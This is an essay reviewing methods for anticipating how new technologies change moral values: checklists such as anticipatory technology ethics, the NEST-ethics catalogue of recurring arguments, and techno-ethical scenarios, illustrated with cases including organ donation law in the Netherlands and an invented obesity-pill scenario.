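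- **Well-being and the common good** covers happiness, health, knowledge, friendship and trust, as well as democracy, culture and vital institutions.

After identifying issues, the ethicist evaluates them by judging how important each one is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and where it conflicts with others. Three further stages are optional. In the design feedback stage, the ethicist helps developers change the product. In the responsibility assignment stage, the ethicist proposes who should deal with each problem. In the governance stage, the ethicist makes recommendations to policymakers.

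### Profiling by ambient intelligence

Brey illustrates ATE with ambient intelligence, which means surroundings with networked sensors and computers that respond to people and what they seem to want. His examples include a fridge that tracks its contents and buys food by itself, and a stereo that picks music to suit the mood in the room. Such systems can build profiles of people's behaviour, and Brey uses this profiling to explain how identifying an issue differs from evaluating it.

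The table applies both methods to a home that profiles its residents. The ATE column mostly follows Brey, while the eTA column is a reconstruction from the nine headings.

| | eTA | ATE |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the system | The developers' plans and existing assessments | Engineers' descriptions, plus forecasts of devices and uses |
| Privacy | Who will see the profiles? | The sensors are hard to notice, so residents may not know that they are being recorded. A device that infers emotions raises the issue whatever its purpose |
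| Other issues | Does the profile give a landlord or retailer power over residents? Will guests behave differently? | Young children and some adults cannot give informed consent to the system's decisions |
| Weighing the issues | Left to the continuing discussion | How serious is the loss of privacy, and does it conflict with security, autonomy or well-being? |
| Result | Advice to developers, updated as the project goes on | An evaluated set of issues, with optional proposals such as limiting storage, encrypting data and dividing responsibility between designers, retailers, government and users |

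ATE gives a fuller and better organised answer than eTA, especially about privacy. Its application level also requires the ethicist to think about different kinds of user, which draws attention to residents whom a developer might forget. But eTA has the advantage of including "control, influence and power" among its nine items, while Brey's much longer list has no entry for power. An ethicist using ATE could still identify the landlord's power by considering autonomy or property, but the list wouldn't prompt them to do so directly.

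The methods also differ in how they would cope if residents' values changed. After fifteen years, many people might regard a home that watches them as caring, and think it negligent to leave an elderly parent in a house without sensors. Neither assessment would include this possibility. An eTA ethicist who was still meeting the developers would at least hear about the new attitude as it appeared, whereas an ATE ethicist who had written a single report would have to start again.

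### Values that are accepted now

Brey writes that an ethical checklist should contain values and principles widely accepted in society and in ethics. This rule makes anticipatory technology ethics a method for identifying ethical issues.

If an ethicist had applied the rule to the contraceptive pill in the 1950s, chastity and male authority would both have been on the list. The ethicist would have correctly recorded the pill as a threat to them, but without indicating that most people would later welcome the change. The pill also separated sex from procreation, which contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships, according to Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek in *Beyond checklists*, who take the point from the philosopher Annemarie Mol. The list would have had no obvious place for this effect.

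Beauty filters, which alter a user's face, raise a similar problem today. Diefenbach (2025) describes an increased desire for cosmetic surgery, known as Snapchat dysmorphia, and says that TikTok announced it would block teenagers from using such filters amid concern about anxiety and low self-esteem. Someone using Brey's list would classify these effects as psychological harm. But filters may also be changing people's idea of what a normal face looks like. If so, future users might regard surgery as ordinary grooming, a change that the assessment would not have predicted.

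Brey acknowledges that checklists are incomplete. For example, some people have proposed that advanced robots should have rights, but most checklists contain no principle that would grant them any. He therefore tells ethicists to also search the literature on the technology and consult stakeholders' moral views or their own intuitions.

With these additions, an ethicist would find the issue of robot rights, because philosophers have already written about it, but would be less likely to find a moral idea that has no advocates yet. The additions also don't help predict how widely an idea will be accepted. An ethicist can learn the arguments for robot rights from the literature, but not whether 5% or 60% of the public will accept them in 2050.

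Brey answers that ethicists should look for important issues and not try to predict debates, and he criticises techno-ethical scenarios on the same grounds. This is reasonable as a division of labour. A developer who must decide next month whether to encrypt residents' data can act on a list of present issues, while a forecast that people will eventually stop caring about privacy might only give them an excuse to do nothing.

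The way Brey chooses values for the list weakens the reply, however. If an issue is real whatever the public thinks of it, wide acceptance is a questionable reason for including a value. In the 1950s, people widely accepted some values that most people now think were mistakes, and there is no reason to suppose that we have stopped making such mistakes. Brey could answer that he requires acceptance in ethics as well as in society, and that ethicists can use their own intuitions to correct the list. This helps, but ethicists share many assumptions with their contemporaries.

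ATE also seems to need a small forecast of values at the evaluation stage, where the ethicist is supposed to estimate how likely an issue is to become significant in society. A forecast of devices and uses may be enough if "significant" means that many people will suffer the harm, but the ethicist has to predict people's values if it means that many people will care about the issue.

An ethicist could combine the two tasks by running ATE with more than one list. Brey already allows separate lists for different purposes, such as lists of European, Asian, conservative or Christian values. An ethicist could also write a list for 2040 that gave privacy less weight or included rights for robots, and compare the resulting issues with those from today's list. Issues identified with both lists would be safer grounds for an expensive design decision. The forecast behind the 2040 list would have to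 come from another method, since ATE does not forecast values.

### The case against checklists

Kiran and colleagues direct their criticism at eTA, although much of it applies to any checklist. They first object that eTA's focus on adverse effects can hide moral improvements. Their main example is telecare, in which nurses look after patients remotely through information and communication technology. Nurses who cannot see a patient cannot judge the patient hastily by appearance, which makes discrimination less likely.

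They also object that a universal list neglects differences between technologies and between users. Some heart patients were supposed to use a mobile device during everyday activities to diagnose disturbances of their heart rhythm. They avoided using it at work and on public transport because its beeps could reveal their heart trouble to everyone nearby. Some elderly people, by contrast, couldn't hear the beeps of their telecare devices. The heading "privacy" could cover the heart patients' concern, but an assessor would probably need to meet them to learn that the beeps caused it.

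Brey can partly answer both objections. At ATE's application level, the ethicist examines particular users and settings, so a careful ethicist could find the beeps. His list also includes goods such as happiness and friendship, though the ethicist still asks whether a technology will damage them.

The most important objection for value change is that an assessor who works from a list treats its principles as fixed, although the technology may alter them. Telecare, for example, might change what people mean by good care. At first, a visit may seem obviously warmer than a screen. After some years, patients and nurses may have found forms of remote care that seem equally warm, and they will judge new devices by that experience. Kiran and colleagues conclude that no one can assess a technology from outside it, because the assessor's standards have developed along with it.

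This criticism is somewhat unfair to Palm and Hansson. It fits their nine headings better than their whole method, because they proposed a continuous discussion and expected the moral framework to develop during it. In *Ethics and technology assessment*, Hansson also presents checklists as only one of three tools, alongside ethical matrices and ethical risk analysis.

Kiran and colleagues propose replacing assessment with "accompaniment", in which designers, users and policymakers try to work out how a technology could play a desirable part in people's lives, rather than whether society should allow it. They first imagine how the technology might affect what its users do, what they notice and how they understand themselves. A telecare device that gives lung patients instructions on how much to exercise, for instance, also makes them partly responsible for their own treatment. The participants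 then discuss whether these effects are desirable and redesign the technology or the rules for its use. People who refuse the technology also take part, because its spread can affect them too. Someone without a mobile phone, for example, still has to deal with friends and employers who expect everyone to be available all the time.

This approach takes value change more seriously than eTA or ATE do, but it doesn't forecast it. Kiran and colleagues offer their theory as a guide for the imagination, and say that it cannot predict the future and that there is no established method for anticipating the soft impacts of a given technology.

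The approach also makes criticism harder. If a telecare company claims that patients now regard a screen as good care, an assessor who believes that all standards are products of technology will struggle to say that the patients have got used to something worse. Kiran and colleagues allow existing ethical theories to inform the discussion, and they think users have a moral responsibility to shape their own lives with technology. This asks a lot of sick people. Kiran and colleagues acknowledge that a patient may have no real choice if the insurer pays for telecare but not for visits.

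Checklists are still used, probably because they are quick and show what an assessor has considered. Hofmann's *Checklists for assessing ethical aspects of health technologies and services* cites one that Reid and Moerenhout published in 2024 for virtual medical consultations.

### Enhanced ATE

The most thorough revision of ATE came from TechEthos, a European Union project that ran from 2021 to 2023. It examined climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality. The project's *Enhancement of ethical frameworks and outline of detailed ethics framework* (2023) covers ATE, an extension called ATE Plus, eTA, ethical impact assessment and several other methods.

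In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) started with Brey's version of anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) and found four gaps when they tried to apply it: foresight was not central enough, the method relied mainly on experts, the time span was unclear, and the analysis concentrated on harm. SIENNA, an earlier EU project, had added more foresight techniques to ATE but kept the involvement of non-experts optional.

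The revision begins by dividing technologies more finely. Climate engineering is a family of technologies, carbon capture and storage is a technology within it, and capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air is a technique. The levels below these are applications and specific cases of use, such as a capture plant at a particular industrial site. The extra levels are meant to make very different technologies easier to compare.

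Umbrello and colleagues then set out six steps:

1. Describe the techniques and uses of interest, such as virtual reality in training.
2. Examine the philosophical questions behind them, such as whether material reality is preferable to virtual reality.
3. Identify the relevant values, returning to the philosophical questions if necessary.
4. Look for the stories that shape people's judgements, such as "the rich get richer, the poor get poorer".
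5. Study the people involved by ethnography, the close observation of how a group lives and works, using those stories.
6. Write practical questions for designers, such as who profits if a virtual reality system changes its users' behaviour.

Umbrello and colleagues are interested in stories because they think people are not fully aware of the reasons for their moral judgements, so a list of principles will miss some of those reasons. They found that people's opinion of a device was closely linked to their opinion of the entrepreneurs and engineers who promoted it. A forecaster could use this finding to anticipate, for example, that opinion of a brain implant might fall sharply after a scandal about the company's founder, even if the implant worked as before.

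They also suggest that people first react to a novelty quickly and spontaneously, then form a more considered judgement based on experience. This is the closest they come to a general claim about moral change, but it is not yet a value forecast because they don't predict whether the later judgement will be more favourable or how long it will take to form.

The most debatable change is that enhanced ATE replaces likely futures with plausible ones. Umbrello and colleagues point out that one can always ask whose judgement a claim about likelihood reflects, and that people can use claims of urgency to gain power. They want several contrasting scenarios that are internally coherent and bring out different ethical problems. But plausibility also depends on somebody's judgement, and it is harder to check. If an expert gives a 70% chance that schools will use virtual reality for most lessons by 2035,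 others can score the forecast and learn how far to trust the expert, which they can't do if the expert only calls this future plausible. A ministry with money to prepare for only one of five plausible futures would also want to know which is most likely.

Enhanced ATE addresses some objections to checklists. Ethicists who use it look for benefits as well as harms, consult people outside the usual circle of experts, and consider how the meaning of a good or bad effect might evolve. This last task allows for value change in a way that Brey's version did not. However, the six steps do not include estimating how much a value will change, or when, so an ethicist who follows them cannot produce a value forecast.

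There is also little evidence yet that the revision works better. Umbrello and colleagues drew on their experience in TechEthos and name empirical evaluation as a next step. One test would have separate teams assess the same brain implant, one using the original method and the other the enhanced one. Five years later, researchers could check which team had identified more of the problems that patients and doctors encountered. Surveying patients' views at the start and the end could also show whether the ethnography had picked up any change in values before it appeared in the survey.

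## Recurring arguments about new technologies (NEST-ethics)

Ethicists who use enhanced ATE look for the stories that shape people's moral judgements. In 2007 Swierstra and Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, had already catalogued the arguments people use to defend such judgements in public. They claimed that debates about new and emerging science and technology (NEST) share a grammar, meaning that people use the same arguments whatever the technology, and each argument tends to provoke a particular reply. If this is right, an analyst can list most of the arguments about a device before the public has heard of it.

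Swierstra and Rip were responding to calls for a special ethics of nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. They thought people had already asked most of the same moral questions about earlier technologies. Their catalogue of recurring arguments describes how people argue and takes no side, so a critic would have to show that it is inaccurate or incomplete.

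In NEST-ethics, a tacit norm is "cold" and one that people are arguing about is "hot". New technologies can make a cold norm hot. For example, around 1995 many people said they didn't want a mobile phone because they disliked the idea of being reachable everywhere. Twenty years later, people got angry at friends who took too long to reply.

### The families of arguments

| Family | Example | Common reply |
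|---|---|---|
| Promises | Nanotechnology will let the deaf hear | Scientists exaggerate to attract money |
| Whether anyone can steer technology | If we don't develop it, our competitors will | Governments and companies fund the research, so they can redirect it |
| Novelty and precedent | Genetic modification only speeds up what breeders have always done | Breeders rely on chance and work slowly, while genetic engineers aim at a result |
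| Moral change | People will get used to brain implants, as they did to IVF | People can get used to things that are wrong |
| Consequences | Nuclear power will supply the energy we need | Wind and solar power could do it instead |
| Rights and duties | Parents should be free to enhance their children | Once some parents do it, the others will have no real choice |
| Justice | The rich will benefit first, but the benefits will reach the poor | The gap between them may still widen |
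| The good life | Humans should not play God | That is a private belief and shouldn't decide public policy |

The families of arguments overlap, since a promise is usually a claim about good consequences. Sceptics can doubt that the promised benefit will arrive, point to side effects, or propose a better way to get it. They can also deny that it is a benefit. Promoters of cochlear implants, which give deaf people some hearing, assumed that everyone would want this, but members of the deaf community, which has its own language and culture, disputed this assumption.

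People can answer an appeal to a right by saying that another principle matters more, that the right doesn't apply to this technology, or that it supports their own side. In the argument about enhanced children, for example, both sides appeal to parents' freedom. People can't dismiss a right as implausible, as they can a promise.

Promoters of a new technology often dismiss arguments about the good life as private convictions, which people are free to hold but shouldn't impose on others. These concerns can therefore disappear from official reports while many people still have them, and a forecaster who reads only the reports will underestimate them.

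The arguments about moral change are rough forecasts of how values will change. The habituation argument is that morality will adapt once people are familiar with the technology. Opponents predict moral corruption. They may fear a slippery slope, where an implant that helps paralysed patients communicate leads to implants that control people's minds. Or they may fear that a technology will spread beyond the place where it is useful, as when sensors designed for hospitals turn everyday life into a medical matter. People rarely attach a date to either prediction. The Dutch Embryo Act is an exception, because it banned the creation of embryos for research but required a review after five years to see whether moral views had changed.

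### A chain of arguments about camera glasses

To build a chain, an analyst starts with the promoters' promise, writes down the likely objections, and then works out how the promoters would answer each of them. For camera glasses, the result might look like this:

1. The maker promises that the glasses will describe the street to blind people.
2. Sceptics doubt that the descriptions will be reliable enough for crossing a road, and add that wearers will film strangers.
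3. The maker launched the glasses as a revolution, but now says they are nothing new, because people already film strangers with phones.
4. Some critics reply that you can see a person raise a phone. Others accept the comparison and conclude that filming with phones needs stricter rules too.
5. The maker appeals to the wearer's freedom of choice. Critics say that the people in the background never chose to appear in the video.
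6. Critics complain that wearers get the benefits while waiters and bus drivers, who cannot walk away, put up with the filming. The maker answers that the glasses will soon be cheap enough for waiters and bus drivers to buy.
7. Critics say that a city where anyone might be recording is a worse place to live, even if nobody misuses the videos. The maker treats this as a matter of taste.
8. The maker predicts that people will get used to the glasses. Critics reply that people also get used to things they have no power to stop.
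9. The maker says that a competitor will sell the glasses anyway. Critics point to the fate of Google Glass as evidence that the public can stop a product.
10. A regulator asks whether the recording light is bright enough, and both sides begin to argue about the light.

Bosworth has already combined the arguments from precedent and habituation by comparing Meta's glasses to camera phones, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission has questioned the glasses' recording light.

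The last step illustrates Swierstra and Rip's claim that a debate usually opens with consequences, moves on to rights, justice and the good life, and then returns to consequences, which officials and engineers find easier to handle. This return suits developers, who can continue as long as they deal with the side effects. But a brighter light doesn't settle whether people want to live among cameras, so that argument can resume at any time.

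The order of the arguments can vary. In the debate about embryonic stem cells, for example, people argued about rights and duties early on. An analyst should therefore use the chain to identify likely exchanges, but not to predict their order. *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009) uses the same grammar to imagine controversies over a future obesity pill, as a step towards writing a full scenario.

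### Nanotechnology

The debate about nanotechnology fits the catalogue well, but this is weak evidence for the catalogue, because Swierstra and Rip took many of their examples from that debate.

The debate over nanotechnology began with very large promises. In 2004 Philip Bond, an American under-secretary of commerce, said it would be unethical to try to halt a technology that might enable the blind to see and the deaf to hear. Critics replied that if nanoparticles were so new, nobody could know how dangerous they were. Promoters then played down the novelty, pointing out that fires and diesel engines had always produced particles of this size.

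In 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, proposed a moratorium on producing nanoparticles, and the debate over nanotechnology became bitter. Greenpeace UK published a fairly balanced report the same year, but a think-tank director and the head of a nanotechnology business association attacked it as propaganda and "industrial terrorism". They apparently expected Greenpeace to oppose nanotechnology and read the report that way.

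After the insurance company Swiss Re published a report on the risks of nanotechnology in 2004, most participants in the debate accepted that nanoparticles might be harmful. Governments paid for research and began to consider regulation. This was the return to measurable consequences that Swierstra and Rip describe, and participants gave less attention to whether anyone needed the products.

The division of moral labour that Swierstra and Rip described seems to have lasted. The DEEPEN project, which studied the ethics of nanotechnology, found that researchers and companies still commonly said that scientists do the science while society and ethicists deal with the ethical implications.

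They also noticed that some promoters of nanotechnology, having seen the public turn against genetically modified crops, wanted to discuss ethics early to avoid a similar conflict. The patterns of argument can therefore change as people learn from previous debates, so a catalogue of them from 2007 will gradually go out of date.

Tissue engineering, which means growing replacement tissue from cells, is another case outside the original study. The debate is mainly among experts, and arguments from consequences are by far the most common, although many publications also discuss rights and duties.

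### The Dutch debate on organ transplants

The Dutch debate on organ donation is a better test because it lasted decades and eventually led to a change in the law. It was mostly about what should happen to the organs of people who die without recording a decision. Donation systems differ mainly in their default for these cases, according to Centrum voor Ethiek en Gezondheid's *Samenvatting Afscheid van de vrijblijvendheid* (2008), a summary of a study of such systems. The default is to leave the organs in place in an opt-in system and to donate them in an opt-out system.

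The Dutch Red Cross proposed an opt-out system for organ donation in 1969, and the national Health Council proposed something similar in 1975. But Parliament passed an opt-in law, which took effect in 1998. In 2008 an official committee recommended registering people as donors if they did not answer a letter, but the government kept the opt-in system.

The ethicist Govert den Hartogh (2003), in *Gift of bijdrage?*, examined the arguments for the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch organisation that studies technology and society. Most of the families in the catalogue are there:

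- **Consequences:** Supporters of opting out pointed to the higher donation rates in Belgium and Spain. Den Hartogh replied that more people died on the roads there, and that some countries' hospitals were better organised, though he still thought the legal system made some difference.
- **Rights:** Opponents appealed to self-determination. The politician Frits Bolkestein put it in a slogan: "We do not belong to the State!"
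- **Duties:** Den Hartogh argued that people have a duty to help someone in serious need if the cost is acceptable and they are uniquely placed to help. A donor normally isn't uniquely placed, since a patient could receive an organ from many people. But once a coordinator assigns each organ to the first suitable patient on the waiting list, that patient depends on one particular donor.
- **Justice:** People who would accept an organ should be willing to give one. Den Hartogh proposed giving registered donors priority on the waiting list.
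- **The good life:** Relatives may have their own idea of a proper farewell, which an operation on the body would disturb.

The debate also includes all three ways of contesting a principle. Den Hartogh argued that a patient's need outweighs a dead person's interest in keeping an organ. He also argued that the right to bodily integrity exists to protect people from assault, torture and mutilation, so it has less force after death. And he thought Dutch people already had very little self-determination over their dead bodies, since they could not have them stuffed, fed to the tigers at Amsterdam's zoo or sent out to sea in a canoe.

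The remaining move is to claim the opponent's principle for one's own side. It appears in the 2006–07 proceedings of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Agnes Kant, a Socialist member, proposed that people who did not respond should automatically become donors but could withdraw at any time. She said this would leave their freedom of choice unchanged.

The catalogue would have been much less helpful for predicting what happened next. Rathenau Instituut's *Tekort aan donororganen* (2003) gives den Hartogh's opinion that the debate had got stuck because people understood bodily integrity too absolutely, and says that proposals to change the system had so far stood no chance. *Forging a fit between technology and morality* (Swierstra, van de Bovenkamp and Trappenburg, 2010) describes a "moral stand-still" in which bodily integrity and self-determination had proved so robust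 that they contributed to the organ shortage. The shortage led people to experiment with technical solutions and to reinterpret parts of morality that seemed more flexible.

A forecaster who believed the habituation argument would have expected these principles to give way as transplants became routine. They held for about forty years, but not permanently. Adults in the Netherlands who ignore repeated letters now generally receive a "no objection" registration, according to *Evaluatie van de gewijzigde Wet op orgaandonatie*, an evaluation of the amended organ donation law.

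It is hard to say whether this is a change in values. Dutch lawmakers may have come to rank patients' needs above self-determination. Or they may have accepted Kant's view that a person who can always object still decides for himself, in which case they kept the value and changed the norm they derived from it. To tell which, a pollster would have to ask separately whether silence should count as consent and whether people should still be allowed to refuse. *De blinde vlek in praktijk en discussie rond orgaandonatie* reports that some ethicists and citizens want to remove the choice altogether, and that they too deny that this conflicts with self-determination.

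### Arguments and outcomes

These cases support the claim that people reuse arguments, but only weakly, because consequences, rights, justice and the good life cover almost any moral argument, including arguments about taxes. Swierstra also co-wrote both the catalogue and the study of the Dutch stand-still, so the study is not a fully independent test. The claims about the order of the debate and about which reply follows which argument are more informative, because they could easily be false.

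For a fairer test, analysts could write down their predicted chains of argument before a debate begins. Other researchers, without seeing those chains, could later classify the arguments made in that debate and in one unrelated to technology. If the chains fitted both debates equally well, NEST-ethics would describe moral argument in general.

Even a perfect catalogue of arguments would not be enough to predict which side will win. Swierstra and Rip compare these debates to an arena, where participants pursue their interests while presenting their case as if they were seeking agreement. The result therefore depends partly on money, votes and organisation, which the catalogue does not cover. It also lacks estimates of how persuasive each argument is, though other researchers have tried to measure this with survey data.

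The catalogue also doesn't show when change will happen. An analyst in 1969 could have used it to predict most of the Dutch arguments, but not whether the law would change in five years or fifty.

The catalogue also does not help analysts anticipate new concepts. In 1968 a committee at Harvard established brain death as a category of death, although a brain-dead patient on a ventilator still appears to breathe. A few years earlier, an analyst could have predicted that someone would argue that the rule against taking vital organs from living people did not apply to certain patients, because this is a standard way of contesting a principle. But the catalogue would not have helped the analyst come up with the new definition of death.

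The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors use brain death, the contraceptive pill and the early pregnancy test to argue that existing accounts of techno-moral change do not fully explain why technologies disrupt morality. They think moral uncertainty is part of the explanation. Such uncertainty is hard to see in a catalogue of public arguments, because people who don't know what to think are less likely to argue in public.

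Generative AI offers a good test of the catalogue, because Swierstra and Rip published it fifteen years before ChatGPT appeared and could not have fitted it to this debate. *The ethics of ChatGPT* (Stahl and Eke, 2023) explores the ethical issues that ChatGPT and similar systems raise, but to test NEST-ethics, researchers would also need to record the exchanges between supporters and critics. For example, if a teacher says that using a chatbot for an essay is cheating, a supporter might reply that schools once worried about calculators, and the teacher could answer that a calculator doesn't choose the argument. Researchers should pay particular attention to any arguments that belong to none of the families, since these would show where the grammar had changed.

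## Techno-ethical scenarios

Techno-ethical scenarios are stories, told in stages, in which a technology disturbs the morality of its time, people eventually settle the dispute, and they then judge the next development by the standards that came out of that settlement. The scenarios try to anticipate how a dispute will end and what people will argue about afterwards, whereas a catalogue of recurring arguments can suggest only what people will say about a new technology.

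Swierstra, Boenink and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the interaction between technology and morality*, proposed a framework for writing techno-ethical scenarios. They thought that other kinds of scenario and technology assessment could anticipate soft impacts but did not account for morality changing along with technology. A research project on scenarios of moral controversy, described by 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, similarly objected that most scenarios start from technologists' assessments, add moral questions haphazardly, and depict societies in which people rarely disagree.

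*Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios* (Arnaldi, 2018) gives the example of two stories about sustainability, one in which households behave responsibly and another in which they behave wastefully. Readers can see from the two stories that people might hold different values, but the characters in either story are unlikely to change their minds. A techno-ethical scenario shows people disagreeing and changing their minds within the same story.

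The method relies on a distinction between morality and ethics. Its inventors, as quoted by Arnaldi, define morality as the values and norms that a community considers very important, which exist mostly as implicit beliefs and routines. Ethics begins when somebody questions them. A scenario therefore starts when a technology makes people argue about a norm and ends when a new version of that norm becomes routine.

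### The three steps

The first step is to sketch the moral landscape. Scenario writers describe the technology and the beliefs, practices and regulations it might affect. They may also describe how these developed, which helps show whether a norm has survived earlier challenges.

In the second step, analysts use NEST-ethics to generate controversies as chains of argument, like the one about camera glasses. According to Brey, they may review the literature or hold workshops with policymakers and experts in technology assessment. They can also consider how the arguments might change the technology. For example, privacy complaints may have led Meta to bring out glasses without cameras.

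The third step is closure, which involves choosing the resolution that seems most plausible and describing the resulting "moral regime" (the rules, procedures and established practices that put moral principles into effect). Closure doesn't require everyone to agree. A country can have a settled law on abortion, with clinics and consent forms, while many of its citizens still think the law is wrong.

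The new regime then becomes the moral landscape for another round. This repetition is the main difference from ethical technology assessment, which can follow a project for years but takes small steps. The scenario method's inventors think such assessment may have trouble anticipating slow moral change.

Arnaldi lists three kinds of historical knowledge that can restrain a scenario writer's imagination: the unintended soft impacts of earlier technologies, the arguments that recur in debates, and how fast different parts of society and morality change. The long Dutch debate about organ donation is a warning that such change can be slow.

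### An obesity pill in three rounds

The obesity pill, the subject of *Exploring techno-moral change*, can illustrate how the rounds fit together. The following story is invented and doesn't come from that study.

| Round | Moral landscape | New development | Controversy | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many people admire self-control and think obesity is partly a person's own fault | A pill removes excess weight for as long as people take it | Supporters promise less diabetes. Critics fear side effects and say people should eat less instead | Insurers pay for patients who are already ill, and everyone else can buy the pill |
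| 2 | Most people regard obesity as treatable, but many cannot afford the treatment | The price falls sharply | Insurers want people who refuse the pill to pay higher premiums. Opponents appeal to the right to refuse medicine | Premiums stay the same, but doctors offer the pill at every check-up |
| 3 | People who refuse the pill have to explain themselves | A company releases a version for children | Some doctors call it neglect to refuse on a child's behalf. Some parents want to wait until the child can decide | Parents may refuse, but they have to see a doctor first |

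In this story, people at first blame someone who is fat for lacking self-control, and by the end they blame them for not taking the pill. People are still blamed for their weight, but by a different standard, which nobody argued for in the first round.

An ethicist with a checklist would probably have found the side effects and the unequal access in round one. The pressure on people who refuse the pill is harder to find with a checklist, because it develops only after the pill has become cheap and ordinary. A scenario is most useful for problems like this, which depend on an earlier moral change.

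The rest of the story also depends heavily on how its first dispute ends. If a few deaths had led regulators to ban the pill, the arguments about premiums and children would never have started. If insurers had covered the pill for everyone from the start, people might have begun much sooner to demand reasons from those who refused it.

The 2009 study was written before drugs that cause substantial weight loss were widely used, so it is a fairer test of the method than any new scenario about the same subject, which would benefit from hindsight. A researcher could compare its imagined controversies with the arguments people have since had about weight-loss injections. Somebody who hadn't followed the later debate would first have to write down what the study implied.

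In *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*, Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink applied the approach to population screening for genetic susceptibility to common diseases. The case resembles the obesity pill, because a test that people can refuse may gradually become one they are expected to take.

### Medical experiments in the Netherlands, 2010–2030

Swierstra and colleagues illustrated their framework with a scenario about biomedical nanotechnology and experiments on human beings. According to Brey, it is set in Dutch society between 2010 and 2030 and considers how advances in molecular medicine, which diagnoses and treats disease at the molecular level, could change the moral practices around such experiments.

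Medical experiments are a good subject for a first techno-ethical scenario because their norms are explicit, appearing in laws, consent forms and the decisions of review committees. The scenario can therefore describe the current norms fairly precisely, and later readers can check whether they have changed.

More than four-fifths of the period has passed. Brey's summary says that the scenario projects several changes in these practices, which is too general to score, so a scorer would have to check each development in the story itself. The next table compares three hypothetical developments, not taken from the study, with the rules of 2026.

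| Possible turn by 2030 | Position in 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors can enter patients in drug trials without asking them | The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022, still normally requires informed consent | Missed so far |
| Researchers can reuse patients' health records unless the patients object | The EU adopted this arrangement in its European Health Data Space regulation of 2025, but most of the rules on research use are due to start in 2029 | Matched in law, not yet decidable in practice |
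| Most Dutch people think it is selfish to refuse to take part in research | The law cannot settle this, and a scorer would need comparable surveys from about 2010 and 2030 | Not yet decidable |

The second row is the most interesting for a forecaster of values. Under an opt-out rule, a patient who does nothing contributes data to research. As with the Dutch organ donation law, such a rule could reflect a change in lawmakers' values, or only in the norm they derive from those values.

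Someone who predicted in 2010 that nothing would change would have been right about consent to drug trials. The scenario would deserve credit for predicting changes that this person missed, such as a move towards opting out, and lose credit for predicting changes that never happened.

The later parts of a scenario are often the most original, but they are also the hardest to test because they depend on earlier events. Suppose a scenario includes a scandal in 2018, a new law in 2020 and a change in public attitudes by 2025. If the scandal never happened, the scorer can mark it as missed but learns very little about whether such a law would have changed attitudes.

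### Choosing the most plausible ending

Everything after the first round depends on how the authors end the first controversy, and the method gives them little help with this.

Arnaldi writes that scenarios are not forecasts of the most likely future. Scenario writers usually describe several different, internally consistent worlds so that readers question their assumptions. But in the third step of the techno-ethical method, authors reduce many possible outcomes to the one they find most plausible. This seems close to choosing the most likely outcome, since authors who thought another was more likely would need some reason to call theirs more plausible.

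*Understanding “plausibility”* (2019) reports that researchers present plausibility as a necessary standard for scenarios but have not agreed on what it means or how to apply it. Precedent, the obvious test, mainly shows that something can happen. A scenario writer who expects people to accept a new fertility treatment can cite IVF, while one who expects resistance can cite the long Dutch refusal to adopt opt-out organ donation. Both precedents are real, so choosing between them depends on the writer's judgement.

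*Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) addresses part of the problem. Ethicists usually start from promises and visions of a technology, and critics, including the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, have warned them not to assume these are plausible. If engineers establish that a sensor cannot measure what its makers claim, scenario writers can leave it out. But that finding won't help them decide whether parliament would ban a sensor that did work.

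Scenario writers could also consult more people. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes NanoFutures, a project at Arizona State University that developed visions of a future with nanotechnology. The plan was to find out which alternatives the public preferred and use those preferences to refine the visions. This would reduce the influence of any one author, but people don't necessarily expect the future they prefer, so the revisions could make a story more attractive without making it more plausible.

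A simple improvement would be to attach a probability to each ending. Suppose that ten people who did not write the story of the obesity pill estimate how the first round will end. On average, they give a 45% chance that insurers pay only for ill patients, 35% that insurers pay for everyone, and 20% that regulators ban the pill. The story uses the first of these endings, which is the most likely but still has a 55% chance of being wrong. If the chosen ending of each of the three rounds had a 45% chance, given what came before, the whole story would have about a 9% chance of coming true.

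With these numbers, the authors could write a second story that starts from the 35% ending and look for problems that occur in both stories, which policymakers could prepare for with more confidence. Some authors may worry that readers will pay attention only to the numbers, or will ignore an unlikely future they could learn a lot from. This concern is reasonable, but authors already judge how likely an ending is when they choose it, and a number would let readers disagree with that judgement.

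### Regimes of responsibility

In his revision, Arnaldi makes the endings more specific by asking people to imagine each one together with a "regime of responsibility". He thinks the original method paid too little attention to responsibility, although a moral regime always includes some arrangement for deciding who has to answer for what.

Arnaldi writes about human enhancement, the use of technical or biomedical means to improve people's performance. Critics say it violates human nature or threatens equality and safety, while supporters say it makes people freer and better off. He thinks this debate has reached a stalemate, partly because enthusiasts forget that society has to accept these technologies and critics forget that many of them are already widely used.

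He contrasts a regime based on controls and sanctions with one based on education and self-regulation. The first usually goes with the idea that people are responsible for the consequences of what they do, and the second with the idea that responsibility is a matter of character. Either can cause a new dispute, since people may object that controls threaten their autonomy or that self-regulation doesn't make anyone follow the rules.

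Suppose surgeons start taking a drug that keeps them alert through long operations. If hospitals regulate its use with blood tests and suspensions, the next argument will probably be over how closely employers may monitor surgeons' bodies. If the profession relies on training and good judgement, the next argument may begin when a patient dies and the family asks why nobody checked. Society has accepted the drug in both scenarios, so a forecast only that people will come to accept enhancement would miss this difference.

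The revision should also make scenarios easier to check. Researchers can find out fairly quickly whether hospitals test surgeons or whether a professional body has disciplined anyone, but "society accepts enhancement" is too vague to check this way. However, Arnaldi doesn't say which regime would be right or give a method for estimating which one people will choose.

### Debate, importance and imagination

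Brey credits scenarios with allowing for moral change, covering a longer period than ethical technology assessment, and including complex patterns of argument. His main criticism is that a forecast of the public debate can miss important issues. This criticism applies especially to the second step, which draws on arguments people have made in public.

He also objects that a scenario may include parochial concerns that an ordinary ethical analysis would set aside. If half the characters in a story oppose a vaccine because it comes from a rival country, a forecaster has good reason to mention this, but an ethicist advising on whether to approve the vaccine can probably ignore it.

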